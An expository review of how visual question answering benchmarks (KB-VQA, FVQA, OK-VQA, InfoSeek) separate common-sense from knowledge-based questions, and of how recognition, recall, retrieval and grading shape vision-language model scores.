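# Knowledge-Based and Common-Sense Visual Question Answering: What Each Measures in Vision-Language Models

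## Visual questions and the knowledge they require

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. Most systems now tested on it are vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images and text as input and produce text. Some test questions require only looking at the picture and using common sense. Others require a fact that most people would have to look up, and models usually score much lower on these. This performance gap sometimes reflects what a model knows or how well it looks things up, and researchers often interpret it that way, but a model can also fail such questions for reasons other than a missing fact.

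*Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two questions about one photograph of a church. One is what day people would usually go to the building, and the answer is Sunday. This question comes from an older dataset called OK-VQA, and its answer depends only on the type of building, so it would be the same for almost any other church. The other question is who designed the building, and the answer is Antonio Barluzzi. Answering it requires identifying the church as Dominus Flevit, in Jerusalem, and then knowing or finding a fact about it that the photograph does not contain. Chen and colleagues filled their own dataset, InfoSeek, with questions of this second kind, and the best models of 2023 did far worse on it than on OK-VQA.

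An entity is a particular nameable thing, such as Dominus Flevit, one person, or one species of moth. Recognition is working out which entity an image shows. The Sunday question is a common-sense question, meaning that an ordinary adult can answer it from the image without consulting any source. The designer question is a knowledge-based question, because its answer depends on a fact that is neither in the image nor common sense.

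### How a picture reaches a language model

*From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book (Vo, 2026), describes a VLM as having three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a connector between them. The encoder usually cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The language model also works on vectors, so it first converts each word or piece of a word (a token) into one. The connector translates the patch vectors into the same format, which lets the language model process them as "visual tokens" alongside the words of the question.

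According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The language model can use the visual details that distinguish Dominus Flevit from other churches only if those 256 tokens preserve them.

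The facts come mostly from the language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) took GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no ability to process images, and kept its weights fixed while training a connector of about 50 million parameters between it and an existing visual encoder. The combined system scored 56.8% with images and 42.3% without them on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of university-level questions about figures. Its language model learned anything the system can state about architects from text. In most VLMs, the encoder and language model are trained together on images and text, so this division is less clear. Lee and colleagues also examined the system's internal representations and found that the visual side already supplies concepts such as "dog", which the language model then translates into its own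 vocabulary. But "dog" is a category, and while the category "church" is enough to reach the answer "Sunday", naming Barluzzi as the architect requires identifying the particular church.

The facts stored in a model's weights are its parametric knowledge, and producing one of them is called recall. Retrieval means fetching text or images from an outside source while answering. *A Comprehensive Survey of Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering Systems* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. Parametric knowledge is broad and needs only a prompt to reach, but it is hard to update, and a model may invent facts. People can inspect and correct a knowledge base, but the system has to find the right entry.

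One system that Chen and colleagues tested finds entries with CLIP, a program that measures how well images and texts match. CLIP compares the photograph and question with 100,000 Wikipedia entries and keeps the five most similar. A second program reads the opening passages of those five articles and writes an answer. If Dominus Flevit is not among the five, the text given to the second program will probably not include Barluzzi's name, however well the program reads. Searching the open web gives a model more sources, but the web changes between one test and the next. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a model crop the picture, search by text or by image, and browse pages.

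### Three meanings of "external knowledge"

Papers on this subject routinely describe their questions as requiring "external knowledge", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The widest meaning is knowledge that the picture and the question do not contain. Deng and colleagues define the field this way, and they give the Sunday question as an example of knowledge-based VQA, since a photograph of a church does not show when people worship. A narrower meaning is knowledge that an ordinary adult lacks. Chen and colleagues use this meaning when they ask whether a person would need a search engine, and it excludes the Sunday question. In *Visual Question Answering*, an early survey, Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) had already observed that the extra information ranges from common sense to encyclopedic facts about one element of the picture, and the questions in KB-VQA, a 2015 dataset,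 carry labels for the level of knowledge they require. The boundary also depends on the person, since an adult who grew up far from any church may have to look up the answer to the Sunday question.

A third meaning, which matters most to anyone building a retrieval system, is knowledge that the model does not have in its weights. If a model can already recall Barluzzi, fetching the article doesn't help, and the system may fetch the wrong one. What counts as missing knowledge differs between models. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 factual questions about images with a version that names the subject in words and needs no image. On these text-only versions, GPT-4o answered 77.6% correctly and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 48.6%. So on at least 29% of the questions, GPT-4o was correct and the smaller model was not.

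Which questions require knowledge from outside the model also changes over time, though unevenly. On the 30,000 questions of Ma and colleagues, with no outside source available, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 43.4% and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 56.3%. Three generations of small Qwen models, with seven to nine billion parameters, stayed almost level at 40.2%, 39.3% and 41.9%. These scores mix recall with recognition, so they are weaker evidence about stored facts than the rewritten questions are. Dataset builders can establish permanently that a fact is missing from the picture and make a reasonable estimate of what adults know, but they cannot label a question as external to "the model", because next year's model may have learned the answer and perhaps been trained on the dataset itself.

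### From the picture to the answer

To get from a photograph of the church to the name "Barluzzi", a model has to see the building, recognise it as Dominus Flevit, and recall or retrieve the name of its designer. Some questions also need reasoning. To say whether the church is older than one finished in 1960, a model must find its date, 1955, and compare the two. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* that a question's wording can remove much of this work. "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" needs only recall, while "When was this tower built?", asked with a picture, also needs recognition.

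A little arithmetic shows why it matters which step fails. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the model recognises the entity, *k* its accuracy on those questions, and *g* its accuracy on the rest, where it has to guess or lean on other clues. Its overall accuracy *A* is then

A = r·k + (1 − r)·g

Two models can have the same accuracy for different reasons. Suppose model X recognises 80% of the entities and correctly answers 45% of the questions about them, plus 5% of the questions about entities it fails to recognise. Its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.37. Model Y recognises only 40% of the entities but correctly answers 85% of the questions about them, with the same 5% on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.37. X's main weakness is factual knowledge and Y's is visual recognition, so they need different improvements. Perfect recognition would raise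 X's accuracy by only eight points, to 45%, but Y's by 48 points, to 85%, assuming each model would answer questions about the newly recognised entities as accurately as it does about those it already recognises.

The same calculation applies to the performance gap between common-sense and knowledge-based questions. For a common-sense question, the model only needs to recognize what kind of thing is in the picture. Modern models nearly always do, so *r* is close to 1. If Model Y also had a *k* of 85% on common-sense questions, it would score about 85% on them and 37% on the knowledge-based ones. Missing facts would not explain this 48-point gap, because they would affect the same 15% of questions of each kind.

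Such near-ties do occur. On the picture versions of the questions by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 37.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.4%. When the questions named the subject in words, the larger model scored 62.0% and the smaller one 48.6%. The larger model could recall much more, but the picture scores did not show this difference.

The formula simplifies how models behave. Recognition comes in degrees, so *r* depends on how one tests for it. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) counted an entity as recognised if the model accepted the right name and rejected three wrong ones of the same type, which is easier than naming it unprompted. They also found that *k* does not measure only stored facts. On 13 to 21% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, a model passed the recognition check, failed the question, and then answered correctly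 once the question named the entity. The model had stored the fact but did not retrieve it when the entity was only shown in the image. The entities a model recognises are also likely to be famous ones, which its training text covers most, so *k* probably overstates its knowledge of the rest.

The quantity *g* covers more than blind guessing. For example, one model that Vo and colleagues examined mistook Mukden Palace, in Shenyang, for the Forbidden City in Beijing. A model that makes this mistake would get a question about the city wrong but could still get one about the country right.

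### Tests that separate the steps

Since a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish Model X from Model Y, researchers change what the model receives and compare the scores.

| Test | What the model gets | What the score helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only | The question, without the image | How many answers the wording gives away |
| Closed-book | The image and the question | Recognition and recall together, with no retrieval |
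| Oracle name | The question plus the correct name of the entity | Recall, with recognition already done |
| Oracle evidence | The question plus the passage or picture that holds the answer | Reading and reasoning, with the fact already found |

The question-only test matters because models can answer many visual questions without the image. Chen and colleagues cite the example "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?", which can be answered without the picture. In the experiments of *MIRAGE* (2026), four frontier models answered the questions of six standard benchmarks without the images and without being told that the images were missing. They kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. *MMGist* (2026) attributes such results to wording or answer options that leave only one plausible reply, and to general-knowledge questions to which the image contributes nothing. To remove such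 questions, Vo and colleagues replaced every image with a white canvas and discarded any question that even one of their four models still answered correctly. A question-only score is still just a rough guide to *g*, because a model that sees the picture without recognising the entity may pick up useful clues, or may settle on the wrong entity and do worse than it would without the picture.

Oracle-name tests come in two versions. Vo and colleagues put the name into the question and keep the image, so the model can still use other visible details. Wang and colleagues remove the image, which gives a cleaner measure of recall from text. In the oracle-evidence test, Ma and colleagues supply the exact Wikipedia sentence or image that contains the answer. A model that still fails has misread the evidence or reasoned badly from it, unless the question or the grading is at fault.

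### How answers are scored

Grading is a source of error in its own right, and three rules are common.

VQA accuracy, which dates from the first large VQA dataset in 2015, compares the model's answer with the answers of ten people. If *n* of them gave the same answer, the model scores min(*n*/3, 1). The official version averages this over the ten ways of leaving one person out, which gives 0.3 for one match, 0.6 for two, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more. Rewarding agreement with people works well for the Sunday question but badly for the designer question, because most of ten passers-by would not know the answer and one correct reference answer would be more useful than their opinions. The rule also matches answers literally, so "Sunday mornings" scores nothing unless one of the ten people wrote exactly that. For InfoSeek, Chen and colleagues therefore accept any of several listed names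 for the same answer, allow dates to be off by a year, and give measurements a tolerance of 10%.

Multiple choice avoids disputes over wording by offering a fixed set of answers, but it also raises the score a model can get by guessing. With four options, a model that recognises nothing should still get about a quarter right, and one that has no record of the designer can choose the most likely of the four names, so both *g* and *k* go up. The options can also leak information. For this reason, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, includes a test with the image and the options but no question. Without images, the GLM-5.2 system scored 42.3% on MMMU-Pro, well above the 12.2% expected from random choice.

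Newer evaluations use a language model to judge free-form answers against a reference. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked 100 of its marks by hand and agreed with 94. Ma and colleagues take a majority vote of three judges, all of which are among the 21 models they test. The way refusals are counted can change a ranking. On Wang and colleagues' picture questions, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 67.6% to 61.4%, but Claude declined to answer four times as often. Counting only the questions each model attempted, Claude was slightly ahead, 70.3% to 69.7%.

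## KB-VQA: one set of pictures, three levels of knowledge

*Explicit Knowledge-based Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Wang, Wu and colleagues at the University of Adelaide, 2015) introduced KB-VQA, the first dataset to label visual questions by the knowledge they require. KB stands for "knowledge base", a database of facts. The dataset has 2,402 questions, written by five people who were asked for three to five about each of 700 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

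Each question has one of three labels, based on a human estimate of the knowledge needed to answer it. "Visual" questions (1,256), such as "Is there a dog in this image?", can be answered using only what standard image datasets teach a system to detect. "Common-sense" questions (883), such as "How many road vehicles in this image?", should not require an adult to consult an outside source. "KB-knowledge" questions (263), such as "When was the home appliance in this image invented?", should require Wikipedia or a similar source.

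One photograph of two giraffes has a question at each level. The visual question is how many giraffes there are, and the common-sense question is whether the image is related to zoology. The KB-knowledge question is what the animal has in common with the zebra. The answer is that both are herbivorous animals, animals, and megafauna of Africa. All three levels use the same 700 photographs, so harder pictures are unlikely to explain lower scores on the KB-knowledge questions.

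The second and third labels match the terms "common-sense question" and "knowledge-based question" fairly well, but some questions with the third label don't require an encyclopedia. Many adults could say without Wikipedia that giraffes and zebras are both African plant-eaters. The questions also concern kinds of things, so a system has to recognise a giraffe or a microwave but never a particular church such as Dominus Flevit. KB-VQA therefore mostly tests knowledge of facts, and the recognition it requires is fairly easy.

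### How Ahab looks up an answer

Wang and colleagues built the dataset to evaluate their own system, Ahab, which looks for answers in a database instead of learning them from examples. The database, DBpedia, holds facts extracted from Wikipedia as triples, each consisting of two things and the relation between them.

Ahab first runs detectors for 224 kinds of object on the giraffe photograph. Two other networks predict the type of scene and attributes such as "zoo". Ahab stores the results as more triples (the image contains object 1, object 1 is a giraffe) and links "giraffe" to the DBpedia entry for giraffes.

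Next, Ahab compares the wording of the question with 23 templates. The zebra question matches a template with two slots, which Ahab fills with the giraffe it detected and DBpedia's entry for zebras. The researchers wrote a database query for each template in advance. The query for this template goes up through each animal's categories, for up to three steps, and returns the ones that the two animals share. The path through the database also serves as a reason for the answer. Ahab gave reasons for 45% of the questions, and human examiners judged more than 80% of those reasons correct.

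Ahab handles common-sense questions in the same way. To decide whether the photograph is related to zoology, it gives each thing it has detected a score

f = 50·f₁ + f₂

Here f₁ is 1 if DBpedia links the thing directly to zoology or lists it under that category, and 0 otherwise. f₂ is the number of other entries connected to both. Ahab answers yes if any score is above 50, so it counts links between encyclopedia articles to answer a question that an adult would answer without thinking.

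### Opposite trends on the same questions

Wang and colleagues compared Ahab with the most common type of neural network at the time, which maps a picture and question directly to an answer. Five examiners rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source, and ratings above 3 counted as correct. Ahab got 69.6% of answers correct, the neural network 36.2%, and people 92.0%.

As questions required more knowledge, the baseline did worse and Ahab did better. People scored about the same at every level, but they could use Wikipedia for the KB-knowledge questions, so their scores are a poor measure of what adults know.

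These results suggest that the performance gap depends on the system as well as the questions. Someone who tested only the baseline would conclude that KB-knowledge questions are the hard ones, and someone who tested only Ahab would conclude the opposite. But the three levels also differ in the types of questions they contain. Two yes/no templates supply almost half of the common-sense questions, and no KB-knowledge questions ask about colour. Either difference could produce a trend by itself.

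We can check this using the scores for individual templates. We can also use a second baseline, since Wang, Wu and colleagues (2017) republished the paper under the same title and replaced the neural network with a stronger one that scored 44.5% overall. The table below averages the template scores, weighted by the number of questions. Its factual row covers the five templates that Wang and colleagues identify as especially dependent on KB-knowledge: an animal's class, an animal's relatives, the year something was introduced, the ingredients of a food, and properties that two things share. Another 487 questions belong to templates outside the four groups in the table.

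| Type of question | Questions | Baseline, 2015 | Baseline, 2017 | Ahab | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 966 | 60.1% | 60.6% | 83.0% | 94.4% |
| Open, about colour | 205 | 14.6% | 36.6% | 29.8% | 93.2% |
| Open, about objects and scenes | 592 | 26.2% | 46.3% | 67.7% | 91.2% |
| Open, factual | 152 | 0% | 0% | 71.1% | 85.5% |

Neither baseline did better on the yes/no questions than a program that always answered "yes", which would have been right 61% of the time. Guessing was a known problem with such questions. Wu and colleagues report that on the large VQA dataset of 2015, a network given no picture could correctly answer more than 78% of the yes/no questions.

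The baselines still fall to zero on factual questions when yes/no questions are excluded, so guessing does not explain their decline. The gap between scores on objects and scenes and scores on facts is larger for the better baseline, at 46 points compared with 26. Almost all of the new network's improvement came from naming objects, scenes, colours and actions, and it did no better on facts. A wider gap can therefore be a sign of better vision, with no change in a system's factual knowledge.

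The evidence for Ahab's upward trend is weaker. Wang and colleagues attribute its errors on visual questions mainly to its object detectors, and it did by far the worst on colour, at 29.8%. Ahab scores 58.0% on the open visual questions in the table, 13 points below its factual score. Without the colour questions, the difference shrinks to about three points, or about five answers on 152 questions. Its scores on the factual templates also vary, from 46.9% for years of introduction to 88.2% for relatives of animals. So Ahab was probably about as good at facts as at objects and scenes, and its apparent improvement with harder knowledge is due in large part to poor colour detection. The two systems' gaps still differ sharply in size, but KB-VQA is weak evidence that the gaps have opposite signs.

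The baseline's training is harder to rule out. It learned from the VQA dataset, in which Wang and colleagues found no questions at the KB-knowledge level. They call this extra data an unfair advantage for the baseline, because KB-VQA was too small to train a large network. That is plausible for questions about objects and colours, but for factual questions the training looks more like a handicap. A network not trained on questions about which order an animal belongs to is unlikely to answer "even-toed ungulate", even if it might have learned to do so from suitable examples.

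These questions suited Ahab. Each one fitted a template for which the researchers had already written a query, and the question writers filled the "concept" slots with phrases that probably had an entry in DBpedia. In the 2017 version, Wang and colleagues name the limited set of templates as the method's main limitation. The system that scored 0% had neither the facts nor any practice at such questions, while Ahab, which scored 71.1%, was supplied with the facts and the means of finding them. We therefore can't tell from these scores how well a network would have done with suitable training.

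### FVQA: questions written from stored facts

The same group fixed two of these problems in its next dataset, *FVQA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016). The researchers left out yes/no questions because random guessing gets about half of them right, and they trained the neural baselines on FVQA's own questions. The dataset has 5,826 questions about 2,190 images, and each question comes with a "supporting fact", a triple that the answer depends on.

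Thirty-eight volunteers wrote the questions, each based on a stored fact. A volunteer picked something in an image, such as a cat, and saw a list of facts about it written as sentences. The volunteer then chose one, for instance that cats can climb trees, and wrote a question that needed both the image and the fact: "Which animal in the image is able to climb trees?" The answer had to be one of the two things the fact linked. This procedure guarantees that the fact exists in a database, but Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) objected in *OK-VQA* that it does not test whether a system can find facts in sources that were not used to write the questions.

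The new system uses a trained network to sort questions into 32 query types, whereas Ahab used hand-written patterns. It answered 56.9% of questions correctly, compared with 43.1% for the best neural baseline and 78.0% for people, who could consult any source. Answers had to match exactly to count as correct, which probably lowered the human score.

The facts come from three databases, and the scores for each give better evidence of a reversal than KB-VQA does. DBpedia supplied 14% of the questions, using facts such as "the Wii is a video game console". WebChild supplied 6%, all of them comparisons such as "a giraffe is taller than a rhino". ConceptNet, a collection of everyday statements about what things are for and where people find them, supplied 80%. The best neural baseline scored 38.4% on DBpedia questions and 52.9% on WebChild questions, while the database system scored 56.7% and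 48.7%. The neural network did better on the comparisons than on the DBpedia questions, and the database system did worse, even though the network had trained on the same kinds of question. The WebChild scores are somewhat noisy because each test split contains only about 180 such questions.

The wording of the questions may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues note that WebChild questions tend to repeat one pattern, such as asking which object in the image is faster or bigger, and a network can learn to pick a likely object without having the fact. The database system identified the right type of query more often for WebChild than for the other two sources, so identifying the query type was not its main problem. When Wang and colleagues gave it the correct query type in an early version of an oracle test, its DBpedia score rose to 66.0%, but its WebChild score was 45.6%, no better than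 before. Its failures on comparisons must come later, when it detects the objects or chooses among the facts.

Other results show that a system can answer correctly without using the right fact. The database system picked the correct supporting fact for only 41% of questions, so on at least 15% it reached the right answer through some other fact. A simple neural network scored 23.0% with both the image and the question, 20.6% with the image alone, and 10.5% with the question alone. It does nearly as well without the question because 83% of the answers are things visible in the image, and naming a prominent object is often enough.

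### One word for two kinds of knowledge

To check that the questions needed outside knowledge, Wang and colleagues asked three people whether each one "requires external common-sense knowledge to answer". At least two of the three said yes for 97.6% of the questions, and for more than 99% of those the judges found the supporting fact useful. This is good evidence that the image alone is not enough, but not that adults would have to look anything up, because the judges were asked about "external" and "common-sense" knowledge together. For example, most adults know that cats climb trees, so this report classes the question that relies on that fact as a common-sense question.

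The 2015 paper gave common sense and knowledge-base knowledge separate labels. Its conclusion describes what Ahab could do "if a knowledge base containing common sense were available", which implies that DBpedia was not one. A year later, the FVQA paper, by much the same team, called its supporting facts "commonsense knowledge", including those from DBpedia. The term now covered almost anything that a picture does not show, rather than only what a person already knows.

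Both uses continue in later papers. *NLKI* (2025), which adds written facts to small VLMs, cites identifying a giraffe as an "even-toed ungulate" as an example of common-sense reasoning, though under the 2015 labels a question about an animal's order requires KB-knowledge. The dataset's name is also used more broadly. In *MaS-VQA* (2026), "KB-VQA" refers to the whole task of answering visual questions with outside knowledge, including methods that use only parametric knowledge, without a knowledge base.

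## OK-VQA: outside knowledge that most adults already have

Marino and colleagues wanted questions written without a particular source in mind, unlike those in FVQA. They also wanted harder questions. Online workers had estimated how old a person would need to be to answer each of 10,000 questions from the large 2015 VQA dataset, and they put the age at ten or younger for more than 78% of them. No children were tested, but the estimates fit the dataset's typical questions, such as "How many apples are there?"

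For the new dataset, OK-VQA (the OK stands for "outside knowledge"), online workers looked at COCO photographs and wrote questions meant to fool a "smart robot". The instructions told them to ask only questions that needed outside knowledge, and not to ask what was in the picture or how many of something it contained. Five other workers then answered each question. Many of the 86,700 questions were still unsuitable, for instance because they asked for a count or did not depend on the picture. Marino and colleagues filtered them by hand and kept 34,921.

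A second round of filtering made guessing harder. Workers who saw snow often asked what season it was, so a system could learn to say "winter" without looking at the image. Marino and colleagues removed questions when more than five had the same most common answer. They also removed questions on which the five workers did not agree at all. The final dataset, released in 2019, has 14,055 questions, with 9,009 for training and 5,046 for testing.

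One picture shows a teddy bear, and the question is which American president people associate with the stuffed animal. The answer is Theodore Roosevelt. Most OK-VQA questions, like this one and the Sunday question about the church, require a system to recognise only what kind of thing is in the picture.

### The first scores

Marino and colleagues trained two of the best VQA networks of the time on OK-VQA. MUTAN scored 26.41% and BAN 25.17%, while the best entry in the 2018 competition on the standard VQA dataset had scored 72.41%. A simpler network that received the question without the image scored 14.93%.

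The OK-VQA paper also introduced a retrieval system, ArticleNet. It combines words from the question with the names of things image classifiers detect, sends these combinations to Wikipedia's search engine, and picks out the sentences that best match the search words. A trained network then looks for the answer in those sentences. ArticleNet alone scored 5.28%, but giving its sentences to MUTAN raised MUTAN's score to 27.84%.

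Marino and colleagues concluded from the 46-point drop that a better network alone would not solve OK-VQA, and that systems would need information from outside the image. They thought the main difficulty was finding the relevant knowledge and reasoning with it, rather than vision, because replacing MUTAN's image-processing network with much weaker ones lowered its score only to 24.74% and 23.64%.

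Other differences between the datasets could also have caused much of the drop. The standard dataset has 1.1 million questions, while MUTAN had 9,009 from OK-VQA to train on. Marino and colleagues tested the effect of size by training MUTAN on smaller portions of OK-VQA, but that cannot show how it would have performed with a hundred times more data. They had also removed the frequent answers, which such networks learn best.

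Wikipedia improved the score by only 1.4 points. ArticleNet may have been bad at finding relevant information, but Marino and colleagues also say that the "major portion" of the dataset requires knowledge outside Wikipedia, "such as commonsense or visual knowledge". If so, even a perfect encyclopedia search would not help with most of the questions. Retrieval helped more with questions about brands and products, where an encyclopedia is an obvious place to look. MUTAN's score on those questions rose from 18.95% to 23.95%.

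### How many questions need looking up?

Marino and colleagues state on the dataset's website that they filtered the questions by hand so that all of them require outside knowledge. Two other groups have checked this claim.

*Select, Substitute, Search* (Jain, Kothyari and colleagues, 2021) sorts OK-VQA questions by what a system has to do to answer them. For 18%, it has to detect an object and then look something up, as in "How many chromosomes do these creatures have?", asked about people. Another 7% require reading text in the image, and 12% call for opinion or speculation, such as guessing what a group of people is celebrating.

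Jain and colleagues do not define the remaining 63%. They offer one example, "If wearing proper glasses what might this picture do?", and say that it perhaps describes the rest best, so it would be wrong to count the 63% as questions that need no knowledge. They also do not explain who sorted the questions or how often two sorters would have agreed. They list "Which of these streets is famous for theater?" as a question that needs only text-reading, which is debatable because reading the street signs doesn't help a person who has never heard of Broadway. The 18% are not all knowledge-based questions in the sense used here, since one of them asks what poachers want from an elephant, which many adults know.

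Their experiments on the 18% of questions that call for a search show more about retrieval than ArticleNet could. Their system replaces a vague phrase in the question with the name of the object, so that "this animal" becomes "elephant", then searches Google and reads the top ten results. It scored 18.07% with the original wording, 28.57% with its own replacements, and 33.55% with replacements written by people. BLOCK, an improved version of MUTAN that did no searching, scored 24.12% on the original questions. The search system therefore beat BLOCK by up to nine points when the query named the right object, but scored six points lower than BLOCK with the vague wording.

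Jain and colleagues also found that 48.9% of the answers in the test set appear in the training set. The networks of the time chose from a list of frequent training answers, so this overlap made guessing more effective. BLOCK scored close to zero on a new dataset with only 11.6% overlap, although that dataset also accepts just one answer per question, which lowers scores. Overlap isn't a flaw in itself, because two unrelated questions can both have the answer "tennis". But it lets a network do fairly well on OK-VQA by learning which of a few thousand everyday words fits a question, without learning what people would call facts.

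Chen and colleagues ran the other check in their InfoSeek paper. Five adults each sorted 100 questions from OK-VQA's training set. They judged that a person could answer 50.8% by looking at the image and 20% without seeing it, and that 29.2% required a Google search. The paper adds the first two figures and reports up front that average adults can answer 70.8% of OK-VQA questions without a search engine.

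The adults judged the questions, but nobody checked whether they could answer them. People may well think they know when the motorcycle was invented until they have to give a year, so 70.8% is probably somewhat too high. Only one person judged each question, so there is no way to tell how much the result depends on who was asked. With 500 questions, sampling error alone is about four percentage points in either direction.

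These weaknesses are too small to reverse the finding. Both checks found that only a minority of questions require a lookup, and even Marino and colleagues' remark about Wikipedia supports this. Many of the questions also look easy. *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering* (Saha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these, such as "What pattern is on the zebras?" and "What is the horse being saddled up for?" OK-VQA's name is accurate if "outside" means outside the image, but most of its questions test common sense, and perhaps a quarter are knowledge-based.

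### PICa: answering from a caption

If most of the questions need only what adults know, a language model trained on a great deal of ordinary text might answer them without retrieval. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, using OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and could not process images. In their method, PICa, one program writes a caption for the photograph, another lists tags for its contents, and GPT-3 receives only this text in place of the photograph.

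The prompt begins with a fixed instruction: "Please answer the question according to the above context." Sixteen solved examples from the training set follow, each with an image description, a question and an answer. The last entry has only a description and a question, and GPT-3 continues the text with an answer. In one case, the caption is "People are standing in a parking lot with some umbrellas as it snows", the question is "What is the warmest temperature at which this weather can happen?" and GPT-3 answers "32 degrees".

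The full version of PICa chooses examples whose questions and images resemble the new one. It also runs five prompts, each with a different set of 16 examples, and keeps the answer GPT-3 gives the highest probability. This version scored 48.0%. MAVEx, the best system trained on the whole OK-VQA training set, scored 39.4% with access to Wikipedia, ConceptNet and Google Images.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the knowledge stored in GPT-3. It could also be that the questions mostly required common sense, or that the examples taught GPT-3 to phrase its answers to match the expected ones. The paper's additional experiments help distinguish these explanations.

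| What GPT-3 received | Score |
|---|---|
| Caption and tags, no examples | 16.4% |
| Caption and tags, 1 random example | 34.0% |
| Caption and tags, 16 random examples | 43.3% |
| Caption and tags, 16 similar examples | 46.5% |
| Caption and tags, five prompts of 16 similar examples | 48.0% |
| No image, 16 random examples | 24.2% |
| No image, five prompts of 16 similar examples | 30.1% |

Answer style clearly affects the score. A single random example more than doubles it, even though an example about another picture is very unlikely to contain the missing fact. The example does show that an answer should be a word or two, with no explanation. GPT-3 even did better with 16 examples and no image than with an image description and no examples. The score of 16.4% therefore greatly understates the model's knowledge.

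But style does not explain why PICa beat the trained systems, because those had learned the dataset's style from 9,009 questions. With 16 random examples, GPT-3 was still 3.9 points ahead of MAVEx. The final few points are harder to interpret because similar questions sometimes have the same answer, so a well-chosen example may give it away. Yang and colleagues got 45.8% when they selected examples by similar wording, and 49.1% when they also used the correct answer to select them, which a real system could not do.

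The second explanation, common sense, is compatible with the first. GPT-3 has to store the fact that trains stop at stations in its weights, just as it stores the date of the first steam locomotive. Without retrieval, nearly everything it used beyond the image description must have come from those weights. We can't tell from the total score which of these two kinds of knowledge produced the correct answers. If 70.8% of the questions are common sense, a system could score 48.0% without correctly answering any that require a search.

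Yang and colleagues' examples include both kinds of question. GPT-3 correctly answered that the train was invented in 1804 and the motorcycle in 1885, and also that you can get bananas at a grocery store and that surfers have to watch out for sharks. Finding out how the points divide would require separate scores for the two kinds. The 500 questions that adults sorted for Chen and colleagues can't provide those scores, because they come from the training set, where PICa gets its examples, rather than the test set.

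Marino and colleagues were right that systems needed information from outside the image, but PICa showed that the model itself could supply it. Without seeing any image, GPT-3 scored 30.1%, which is higher than MUTAN's score with both the image and Wikipedia. Earlier results that Yang and colleagues collected had also suggested this. ViLBERT, which was pretrained on images and text, scored 35.2% with no knowledge source, while ConceptBert scored 33.7% with ConceptNet.

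### What the captions leave out

A caption such as "A row of motorcycles parked next to each other" names kinds of things but leaves out most of what the photograph shows. When Yang and colleagues replaced the machine-written caption with five captions written by people, PICa's score rose from 46.9% to 53.3% (both without tags). GPT-3 had the same stored knowledge in both cases, so the thin description had lost it at least six points. This weakens the claim that OK-VQA is difficult mainly because of the knowledge it requires. Marino and colleagues had tested vision by swapping image networks inside MUTAN, but a system that lacks the relevant facts gains little from better image features.

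Captions would work much worse for a question about who designed Dominus Flevit, because a typical caption would describe the building only as a stone church. PICa's strong performance is further evidence that OK-VQA rarely tests the recognition of particular entities.

Yang and colleagues also tested PICa on VQA v2, the later version of the standard dataset, where many questions are about visual details such as the colour of a jacket. PICa scored 56.1%, against 73.8% for a trained network called Oscar. The best PICa score on OK-VQA was only eight points lower than its VQA v2 score, while the trained system MAVEx scored 34 points lower on OK-VQA than Oscar did on VQA v2.

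Part of this narrowing comes from GPT-3's knowledge and part from PICa's limited information about the images. People who see only a caption and the question score 57.5% on VQA v2, so PICa was already close to the accuracy that captions allow. As in KB-VQA, the size of the gap depends on vision as well as knowledge.

### Scores from 2021 to 2026

After PICa, researchers combined language models with other sources of information. Saha and colleagues describe two of these systems. KAT merges GPT-3's output with facts from Wikidata, and Prophet trains a small VQA network to suggest candidate answers for the GPT-3 prompt. VLMs that take the image directly then outperformed the caption-based approach.

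| Year | System | Outside source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MUTAN | None | 26.4% |
| 2019 | MUTAN with ArticleNet | Wikipedia | 27.8% |
| 2021 | MAVEx | Wikipedia, ConceptNet, Google Images | 39.4% |
| 2021 | PICa | None | 48.0% |
| 2023 | PaLI-X | None | 66.1% |
| 2025 | ReAuSE | Retrieved text | 65.7% |
| 2026 | KBMR with OMGM | Retrieved text | 79.3% |

Google's PaLI-X, a VLM with 55 billion parameters, reached 66.1% in 2023 without retrieval. Retrieval systems scored about the same two years later. ReAuSE, from *Retrieval-Augmented Visual Question Answering via Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines* (2025), scored 65.7%, compared with 66.1% for Google's 562-billion-parameter PaLM-E. A search system from *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (2025) scored 66.0% with an eight-billion-parameter model, but a language model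 graded its answers, so this score isn't directly comparable with the others.

The highest score, 79.3%, is from August 2026. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) achieved it by adding a new retriever, KBMR, to OMGM, an existing system that had scored 66.6%. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same, so the gain of almost 13 points is good evidence that retrieval can help on OK-VQA after all.

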